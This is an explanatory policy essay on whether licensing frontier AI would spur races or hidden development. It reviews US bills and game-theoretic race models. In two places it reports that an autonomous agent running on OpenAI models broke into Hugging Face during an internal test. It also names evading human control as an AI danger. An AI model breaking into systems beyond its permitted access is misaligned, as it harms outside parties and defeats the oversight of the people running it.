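# Does licensing AI development cause races and hidden development?

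## What is a licence to develop AI, and why might it backfire?

A licence to develop artificial intelligence is official permission that a developer must hold before it trains, uses or releases an AI model. Drug companies, banks, airlines and power stations already work under similar rules. In December 2026, members of the US Congress were circulating several proposals to extend some form of licensing to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best at the time. China already has its own approval system.

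Supporters of licensing want an authority to check AI models for dangers before they can do harm. These dangers include helping with biological or chemical weapons, enabling large cyberattacks, and evading human control. Some critics say a licence would be expensive and slow, an objection people make to most regulation. The more serious objection is that a licence would increase the danger, either because developers who need one would lose ground to those who don't and everyone would rush, or because the work would continue where inspectors couldn't see it.

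In this debate, a race is competition in which each party goes faster or spends less on safety because it expects a rival to get ahead. Covert development is building AI while hiding it from an authority that would forbid or inspect it. Proliferation is the spread of a capability, or of the means to build it, to more actors. Each can happen without the others. For example, two companies can race publicly, and a capability can proliferate because someone posted it openly online.

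### How developers make a frontier model, and where a licence fits

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, the legal analyst Gregory Smith (2024) divides AI development into three stages. First, a company gathers thousands of specialised chips into a computing cluster or rents time on someone else's. The second stage is training, in which the model starts as a structure of random numbers with no abilities and gains them by processing enormous amounts of data. The last stage is deployment, when people start to use the finished model. Some companies keep the model on their own machines and sell access through a website. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and after that nobody can take it back.

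A government could require permission at any of these points. Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI as an example, since Microsoft supplied the data centres in which OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft would need a licence to use the data centre for training such models. OpenAI would need a second licence to train a frontier model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. The regulator could attach conditions to each licence, such as protection against theft or tests for dangerous abilities. Smith also describes simpler versions, in which one licence could cover the whole process, or a developer could need a licence only at release, with approval depending on how it had behaved during training.

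*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It gives several reasons not to rely only on checking the finished product. A thief can steal a model before its release. Developers use their models in-house and try them on small groups first, so the line between development and deployment is blurry. Some models may never reach the public, because the developer uses them to make other products to sell. The paper compares a release licence to drug approval, and a development licence to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before a test flight. It limits the case for licensing to the highest-risk AI work, and judges that licensing the models available in 2023 could be an excessive burden.

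*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the most extensive licensing scheme, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. To train a model with more than some large amount of computation, a developer would first need an authorisation covering a timeline, a forecast of the model's abilities and a security check. During supervised training, the regulator and the developer would list requirements and design an experiment to show that each is met. The developer could release the model only after it passed these tests.

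### Four things that are easily confused with a licence

Under registration, a developer tells the government who it is and what it is building, but the government can't refuse permission. An audit is an outside check on whether a company follows its safety rules, and the company usually keeps working during it. Under liability, the developer pays after its model causes harm. Smith says the main reason people want licences for frontier AI is that payment after a catastrophe may come too late to be of much use.

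Release approval, which journalists and politicians often call licensing, is a narrower rule under which a finished model needs clearance before the public can use it. Under release approval alone, a company can train any model and use it internally, including to build the next one. It loses sales while it waits for clearance, but its research can continue, whereas a licence requirement for training can stop the research itself.

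A government could also license the company instead of the model. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a scheme modelled on bank charters (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would apply to a new authority. Every charter would come up for renewal after ten years.

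Of these instruments, only permission makes a developer wait for somebody else's decision. Registers and audits cost money and expose information, and fear of damages may make a company more careful, but the developer still chooses its own pace. Arguments about racing therefore apply most strongly to permission rules and only weakly to the others. People who object to "licensing" in general can end up opposing a bill that doesn't require a licence.

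### From a 2023 hearing to the bills of 2026

The idea entered American politics with industry support. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president soon said something similar. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included a licensing regime. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead imposed reporting requirements, which are closer to registration. The Trump administration then turned away from the whole approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's policy as removing obstacles so that the United States wins a global AI race.

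Events in 2026 reopened the question. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all called for slower development. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, President Trump dismissed the calls and described the idea that AI would destroy the world as a hoax. Later that month, the companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump.

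Four proposals matter most for the licensing question, and they differ a lot in who would need permission for what.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, uses a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. As Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains, developers above it would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. To release a model, developers would have to take part in the testing, but the article mentions no requirement that the model pass. Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a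 plan for permanent oversight that covers licensing requirements, among other things.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, would license auditors rather than developers, and its use of the word "license" has probably caused some confusion. Developers above 10^26 operations would have duties that grow with their size. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI over three years and has revenue above $50 million would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. If its spending exceeded $10 billion and its revenue $5 billion, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also assess how it handles catastrophic risks. No developer would need advance permission to train or release anything, although the government could suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic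 risk". A revision that Trahan proposed in November would keep stricter state laws in force.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, comes closest to a licence in the ordinary sense. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. "Release approval" is a more precise term. They also say the act would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does under a nominally voluntary scheme that began with an executive order in June.

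The SAFE AI Act is so far only a discussion draft, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including use by the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The draft also goes further than the other bills by allowing CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This is a legal form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the recent bills, and their main complaint is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

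| Proposal | Whom it covers | What depends on official consent | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Release, which is open only to developers that take part in testing | Department of Energy |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger spenders | Nothing in advance; the government could suspend dangerous work | Private auditors holding a federal licence |
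| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Developers of advanced models | Release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | Frontier developers | In-house use and release both wait for tests; Commerce could veto a release and CAISI could require limits on capability growth | Government evaluators inside the companies |

None of these is law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need either the signature of a president who has repeatedly rejected this kind of regulation or enough votes to override a veto.

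### The racing claim, step by step

The usual claim is that if we license our developers, the other side will race ahead. This argument has at least three premises and fails if any of them is false.

1. The licence slows the developers it binds.
2. Some rival outside the licence is close enough for the delay to improve its chances.
3. Somebody changes speed in response. The rival might invest more because the lead now looks within reach, or the licensed developers might cut safety work to make up the lost time.

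The first premise depends on the stage at which the licence applies. The MONITOR Act would hold up sales, while the SAFE draft could hold up research. It also depends on how long the delay lasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. Such a wait could erase a developer's whole lead over a rival three months behind, but only a small part of a two-year lead.

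The third premise gets the least attention, but the claim probably depends on it. A rival that already spends all the money and uses all the chips it can get cannot speed up when another developer has to stop for a licence. It may still overtake that developer, which may be a very bad outcome, but the race would be no faster. Similarly, Amodei's own reason for rejecting a complete pause, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, would hold even if no rival changed its pace. A rival that was hurrying out of fear might even relax once the leader slowed down. The logic of the claim doesn't rule this out, so evidence has to settle how rivals would respond.

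The effect of a licence also depends on which competitors it leaves out. An American licence would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike, so none of them would gain on the others by obeying it, apart from differences in how quickly each gets approved. But it would not bind a laboratory in China, which could gain on all three. The same law could therefore ease the race among American developers and intensify their race with foreign ones. The overall effect depends on which race was driving developers' decisions before the law.

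The argument needs all three premises to be true, so moderate confidence in each supports only weak confidence in the conclusion. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true would be about 34%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the premises are probably not independent, since a very strict licence makes the first more likely and perhaps the third as well. The claim that "this would slow our companies down" is only the first premise, though it is often treated as the whole argument.

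### The concealment claim, step by step

The second claim is that developers would respond to a licence by hiding. It needs three premises as well.

1. The work is worth doing in secret.
2. The developer can get what it needs (chips, electricity, data, skilled people) without going through the licence.
3. The chance of being caught and punished is small enough.

Secrecy removes most of the ordinary commercial reward, because a company can hardly advertise a model it has no right to possess. But the company can still benefit from using the model privately. As Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, a developer can use a model internally to create intellectual property and sell that. A model that speeds up AI research would be even more tempting to develop in secret, and so would one with military uses. This suggests that governments and the most advanced companies have more reason to hide their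 development than an ordinary start-up does.

The first and third premises fit together in a simple inequality. Let G be the extra gain from developing in secret, compared with applying for a licence or giving up. Let p be the chance of detection and L the loss that follows from it. A developer that cares only about its expected returns will hide if

G > p × L.

The penalties in the bills give some idea of L. At the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day, a full year of violation costs $365 million. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fine is at most about 11% of its average yearly spending. With an even chance of detection, the expected fine is half that. A company that expected a decisive lead from the model could bear it, although Biometric Update judges the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies. The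 AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That is up to $7.3 billion a year, which would be much harder to bear. L can also include losses that a bill need not state in dollars, such as the loss of a business that was otherwise legal.

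Multiplying the premises together makes the concealment claim less likely, but a larger number of developers makes it more likely, because only one of them has to hide. If twenty organisations could each train a dangerous model, and each had an independent 3% chance of doing so secretly, the chance of at least one secret project would be about 46%. With three such organisations, it would be 9%. The claim is therefore much stronger if more organisations gain the means to build frontier models, and the best-known critics start from this point.

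A developer can also hide what it is doing without smuggling chips into a secret site. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the company, as the first of five main challenges for an approval system. A licensed developer with a finished model awaiting clearance already has the chips, the staff and the model. It only has to let its own engineers use the model early and tell nobody, so the second premise is true by default for this kind of concealment. Moving openly to a country that doesn't require a licence evades the rule without hiding anything.

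### What the critics say about enforcement and competition

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement and train models anyway. To stop them, governments would have to monitor data centres. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, a model of any given ability gets cheaper to train every year, so governments would have to monitor ever smaller operations in ever more countries. They note that training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also estimate that Falcon, one of the best open language models when they wrote, would cost less than $1 million to train. Its makers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices Narayanan and Kapoor quote, $1.44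 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore assumes a price near the low end, though the higher figure also supports their argument. They conclude that a licence would "at most, buy a few years of time".

A 44-fold fall in seven years means that the cost halved about every 15 months. If language models followed the same path, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million a little over four years later, which agrees well with "a few years". But this calculation is for a model of fixed ability, and the frontier keeps moving. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that investment in frontier training was doubling every nine months, with a billion-dollar model likely by 2027 if the trend held. Older capabilities therefore spread to many actors, while only a few very rich ones can afford to work at the frontier. This makes the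 critique strong against a licence meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of circulation for good, but much weaker against one that covers whatever the leading developers are doing this year. The second kind of licence is the one relevant to a race between those developers.

People who think safety research is behind and could catch up are mostly asking for a delay of a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too short to justify licensing.

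Narayanan and Kapoor also object that if only a handful of licensed companies are allowed to build the best models, thousands of applications will depend on the same few systems and share their security flaws. Those companies will also gain influence over public opinion and the regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profit organisations to build and examine the most advanced models. They may well be right about power, but their preference is in tension with the claim that licensing causes races. If there are more developers at the frontier, there are more who can fear being overtaken and who might hide their work.

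Tom Wheeler ran a licensing system as chair of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Wheeler argues that licences exclude competitors and enrich those who already hold them. He recalls that broadcast licences originally came with duties to the public, and that the industry got those duties weakened or removed over time while keeping its protection from competitors.

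Wheeler also thinks an AI licence is impractical because of "pirate AI". Setting up an unlicensed radio station is easy, and one that the FCC closed down consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Unlicensed AI is just as easy, since anyone can download a free open-weight model and modify it. The comparison is useful but has limits. AI is harder to police than radio in one respect, because a pirate station has to broadcast and the FCC can find it with direction-finding equipment, whereas a model in private use sends out no such signal. But the attic pirates ran small local stations, and somebody who modifies a free model on a laptop is likewise using a weaker system that others have already published. That is proliferation, which has little to do with the secret development of a frontier model. Wheeler does support regulation, calling Altman's 2023 proposal two-thirds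 right and arguing for a new federal agency with enforceable standards for everyone who offers AI, whether or not they hold a licence.

### The supporters' reply, and the right comparison

Supporters of licensing say that the critics have the causation backwards, because competition without rules already rewards haste. Schiff made this case in October 2026, two months before introducing the MONITOR Act. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his argument that companies that put safety first risk falling behind those that don't, so voluntary restraint is hard to sustain, however sincere the people involved. Schiff called this a collective action problem. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each has reason to keep going as long as the others do. A rule that binds all of them removes the competitive disadvantage of being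 careful.

The reasoning is sound for the companies that the rule binds. But Schiff described the problem as one facing the whole industry globally, and an Act of Congress binds only those within reach of American law. Supporters and critics both assume that developers respond to what their rivals are free to do. They disagree about which rivals matter, and about whether a licence at home makes a wider agreement easier to reach or only lets developers abroad take the lead.

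A race that follows the introduction of a licence does not by itself show that the licence caused it. Developers were racing before any of these bills existed, and beating China was already declared American policy. Judging the licence's effect means comparing how fast competitors go, and how much they spend on safety, with what they would have done without it. For example, a foreign laboratory might double its spending in the year after the United States adopts a licence. If it had also doubled its spending in each of the two previous years, the licence probably changed nothing. If its spending had been flat, the critics would have real evidence, though new chips or a technical breakthrough could still explain the increase.

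The share of frontier work that an authority can see, with and without a licence, is a fairer measure of hidden development than the number of covert projects. Where no authority forbids or inspects AI development, the number of covert projects is zero by definition, so a licence can only leave it unchanged or raise it. But a government without a licensing system may still not know what developers are doing. According to Broadband Breakfast, the system that broke into Hugging Face was using a model that OpenAI had not released, and the public found out because OpenAI disclosed it. If a licence drove two developers into hiding and brought ten others into view, the number of covert projects would rise even though the authority could see more of the work.

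## What do mathematical models of AI races predict?

Researchers can't run the AI industry once with licensing and once without it, so economists, philosophers and computer scientists have built small mathematical models of races. In these models they can add a rule, or restrain a single competitor, and work out how the others would respond. The results follow from the assumptions, so they are weak evidence about what real companies will do. They are more useful for identifying the conditions under which licensing would cause a race. Across the models, a rule that binds every competitor lowers the danger more than a rule that binds only one. The models differ in how an unrestricted rival responds when its competitor slows down, which matters at least as much for licensing.

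### Trading safety for speed

The earliest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

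A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable anyone is, themselves included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. In exchange it adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. When these two effects balance, no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The balance lies at

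s = μ / (e × n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle at 0.2, which makes it 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Disaster is more likely here when teams know more about each other. If every team can see every other team's capability, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take the gamble of dropping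 precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

A newer model supports the worry that races with more competitors are riskier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, presumably because they would rather take the gamble than leave it to a rival.

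A licence that is expensive to get keeps some developers out. In both models, having fewer developers would usually lower the risk, even if the licence had no other effect. It would also concentrate power in the way Narayanan and Kapoor object to, a drawback that the disaster figures don't include.

### Two firms and a moving safety line

In the 2013 model everybody chooses once, at the same moment, so nobody can answer a rival's restraint with restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like. Meanwhile safety research moves a line forward. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good, can happen only while the more capable firm is beyond the line. The symbols are:

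- a, a firm's speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed);
- g, the speed at which the safety line advances, somewhere between 0 and 1;
- λ, the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives while the leader is beyond the line;
- α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own capability increases;
- β, the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability increases (β is smaller than α, so both firms gain when both advance);
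- r, the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values profit the later it comes.

In the full model, the hazard rises with distance beyond the line. A constant hazard simplifies the arithmetic and leads to the same three outcomes.

Start both firms level, exactly on the line, with each earning profit at a rate of 1. If they pace, both move at speed g and stay on the line. There is no danger, each firm's profit grows at the rate g(α − β), and the whole future stream is worth

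P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profit grows faster, at α − β, but a disaster could end it at any time. A firm has to discount for that danger as well as for delay, so the stream is worth

R = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Joint pacing pays more than joint racing when P is larger than R, which happens when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger that racing adds, and the right side is the growth that pacing gives up. If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the right side is 0.5. With a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.345, so both would be about 16% better off if they paced. With a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435, and both would rather race.

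This condition compares two things that the firms could do together. It doesn't settle which of them would last, because a firm controls only its own speed. For that Fudenberg and Koh derive two equilibrium cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing lasts and permanent pacing from a level start does not.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing cannot.

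In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The lower one has the same value as the payoff condition but must be derived separately. Only the leader determines the danger, so a firm that breaks away from a pacing rival faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. Therefore, if joint racing is better for the firms than joint pacing, either firm can do better by breaking away, however the other responds.

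The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will never slow down. If the firm slows alone, it gives up the growth from its own capability, worth α, and still loses the β that a slower rival would have spared it. The danger therefore has to be greater before slowing is worthwhile.

With a hazard of 0.9, the example falls between the cutoffs. Both firms prefer pacing, and it would last once they reached it, but neither can reach it alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard that rises with distance and gives racing the same value of 0.345. If the leader slows until its rival draws level but the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race again and earns only 0.340. The game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also has three ranges of risk, and both safe and unsafe play are stable in the middle one, where the maximum risk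 is between about 52% and 92%.

Between the cutoffs, a licence only has to move both firms from racing to pacing, since neither then gains by openly going back. This is the collective action problem that Senator Schiff described, and the supporters' argument is strongest here. Above the upper cutoff, the firms may pace without a law. Below the lower cutoff, both firms are better off if both race, so a law would have to hold them back for as long as it lasted. Society might still want that law, because these firms consider only their own lost profits and not everyone else's losses.

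Governments can also lower the cutoffs by speeding up safety research. If safety research advanced at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.9 would be more than enough to rule out a permanent race.

### Where regulation would lower welfare

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) focuses more on the case of low danger and examines when a government should step in at all. In its model, developers work through a series of steps towards a final prize, and each can follow safety rules or ignore them. An unsafe developer saves money and works k times as fast, but has a probability q of losing everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whoever does best.

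In a short race, the final prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. Two unsafe developers reach the prize k times sooner than two safe ones, but lose it with probability q. When q is above 1 − 1/k, the group is therefore better off if everyone plays safe. But safe play prevails through imitation only when q is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3k), because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

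For developers who work 1.5 times as fast when they ignore safety, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, regulation helps because everyone would be better off if developers worked safely, but most end up ignoring safety. Above 78%, regulation changes little because developers learn to be careful without it. Below 33%, it lowers welfare by slowing work that was worth the risk. Regulation helps over a wider range when more than two developers are racing, since it takes only one reckless competitor to beat the careful ones.

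Han and colleagues give the opposite advice for long races, in which steady income matters more than a distant prize. Developers in these races can be too cautious, and in the middle range less monitoring raises welfare.

This model defines "welfare" as the developers' average payoff. That makes sense for a chatbot that might fail commercially, but much less for an AI system that might help somebody make a biological weapon, since most of the people harmed would not be developers. The lower threshold is therefore a poor guide to the dangers that motivate licensing.

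The results on punishment are more relevant. A developer caught ignoring safety loses its income for that step, which hardly matters in a short race. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000 and the income available over all 100 steps is 400. Even losing all later income didn't change the outcome. The daily fines in the American bills would have the same problem if a company expected its next model to settle the race.

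*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises later work on how to set penalties when risks are uncertain. Penalising all unsafe development reduces it where it is harmful, but also suppresses beneficial risk-taking. Penalising only developers who volunteered to follow safety rules and then broke them avoids most of that loss. A licence that every developer must hold is closer to penalising all unsafe development. How much innovation it suppressed would depend on how well the government could tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

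### Progress that rivals cannot see

Between the two cutoffs, each firm paces itself because the other would notice a breakaway and start to race. However, AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals may not notice a breakaway until release.

Fudenberg and Koh add this by giving every AI model a lag, L, between development and release. A firm that secretly speeds up has L units of time before its rival can respond. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g) × L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. A longer lag therefore gives firms a stronger incentive to cheat.

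In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61 units of time, roughly how long two racing firms would take to increase their profits by 84%. Pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than this, because with a longer lag a firm does better by breaking away. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, and below the lower cutoff, it fails however short the lag is.

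Release approval could make this worse, because rivals may learn about a finished model later if it has to await clearance, unless the authority tells them something in the meantime. In the example, lengthening the lag from 0.5 to 0.7 would break a stable slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased models, which resembles one part of the SAFE AI Act draft. The evaluators' reports would have to reach rivals in some form, or the regulator would have to respond on the rivals' behalf.

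These results seem to contradict the 2013 finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, but the models allow different responses to that knowledge. In the 2013 model, a leader that sees a rival close behind can respond only by cutting precautions. When firms can keep adjusting their speed, they can also reward a rival for restraint or punish it for speeding ahead.

Partial transparency may still backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops development can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because neither firm can count on its rival to respond to a stop in time. Each firm also suspects that its rival may never stop. When that suspicion is strong, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. When it is moderate, stopping at once can also be an equilibrium.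 But as detection then gets faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first, and stopping at once is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again only when detection is very quick. A government that builds an inspection system slowly could pass through the intermediate speeds at which early stopping fails, although this result depends on how much the firms trust each other at the start.

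### How much slower, and how much safer?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds some numbers for how large these effects might be, all based on illustrative inputs. In its model, three labs divide their compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

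In one model, racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all labs instead follow a rule set to maximise their joint payoff, they put 0.06% into capability research and finish in 69 months, with a 5.8% chance of catastrophe. That risk falls to 4.1% if every lab must also devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of the usual 5%.

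Gan assumed the racing figures in this comparison, taking the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusting the strength of competition until labs chose a 50% share. Only the common-rule figures are results of the model. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, the risk under a common rule is 3.8%, so the rule still lowers risk, but by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

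The two speeds differ so much because a lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Under a common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts total hazard by 0.25%. A racing lab requires a cut of about 8.3%. Its threshold is 0.5 points higher because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and another 7.5 points higher because a month's delay hurts its chances of winning the commercial prize. Adding labs raises the threshold further. Two labs would use 11% of their compute for research, with a 53% risk, while four would use 95%, with an 81% risk.

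Modest restrictions achieve little in this model. If x is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research, the time T in months comes from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x).

At x = 50 this gives 18 months, and at x = 25 it gives 22.1. Halving the research share adds only about four months and lowers the risk to about 66%. The delay is this short because progress depends on the square root of research compute, and the labs' stock of chips doubles every six months. Even a 5% share leaves the risk at 40%. If politicians would tolerate no more than a year's delay, the best common rule gives a risk of 47%.

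Rules on safety alone also leave the risk high. When every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety but may choose its own speed, research rises to 75% of compute and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, the voluntary accord of September 2026, which has no terms on speed, doesn't slow the race in this model. Most of the bills before Congress don't limit speed either, though the SAFE AI Act draft does.

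Gan finds that labs would also slow to the coordinated pace, even with no limit on their speed, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and they would have no motive to race. This result assumes that publication is complete and instant, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings.

The point most open to dispute is how much the extra time improves safety. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level removes nearly two thirds of the remaining danger, and that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. If time taught researchers nothing about safety, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. People who disagree about licensing may be disagreeing about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

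### Two governments and a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or declare a moratorium. Racing improves a state's odds of building it first, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1. C is the harm from losing control, which falls on both states. If C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

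The formulas give two thresholds for the case where two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Pausing is the better choice if C exceeds about 1.6 when the rival pauses, or about 8.9 when the rival races. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.6, and both pause without any agreement when it is above 8.9. Between these values, each government wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they can trust each other.

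The thresholds fall if second place is less disastrous. For example, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 when the loser gets 30% of the value of winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes since 2023 show governments moving towards higher values of C. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration turned against this kind of regulation. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. The model doesn't depend on their affiliation, but its result depends mostly on the value chosen for C, and both governments have to agree on that value. If Washington believed C was 10 and Beijing believed it was 1, Washington would pause and Beijing would race.

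### When the rule binds only one side

An American licence would be a common rule among American companies but a one-sided rule relative to everyone else. The table shows the chance of disaster in four of the models, or the hazard for Fudenberg and Koh. Gan calculated the one-sided figure for three labs. The other one-sided figures come from restraining one party in the papers' formulas and letting the other choose freely.

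| Model | No rule, all race | One-sided rule | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues: two teams that know nobody's capability | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Gan: three labs, one of them restrained | 75% | 57% | 6% |
| Roussel and colleagues: two equal states | 15% | 12% | 0% |
| Fudenberg and Koh: two firms | hazard of 0.9 | hazard of 0.9 | no hazard |

In the 2013 model, the unrestrained team can take less risk and still beat a cautious opponent, so it raises its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82 and wins two-thirds of races. The restrained team wins less often but never causes a disaster when it wins, and its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

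The labs in Gan's model respond similarly but less strongly. When one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would come from applying the same limit to all three. Rivals slow down if the prize makes up a large part of what a lab stands to gain, because their odds have already improved and they have proportionally less to win by hurrying. If the prize makes up only a small part, they speed up a little when one lab starts to hold back. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the border between these cases, so it would be unwise to rely on rivals slowing down.

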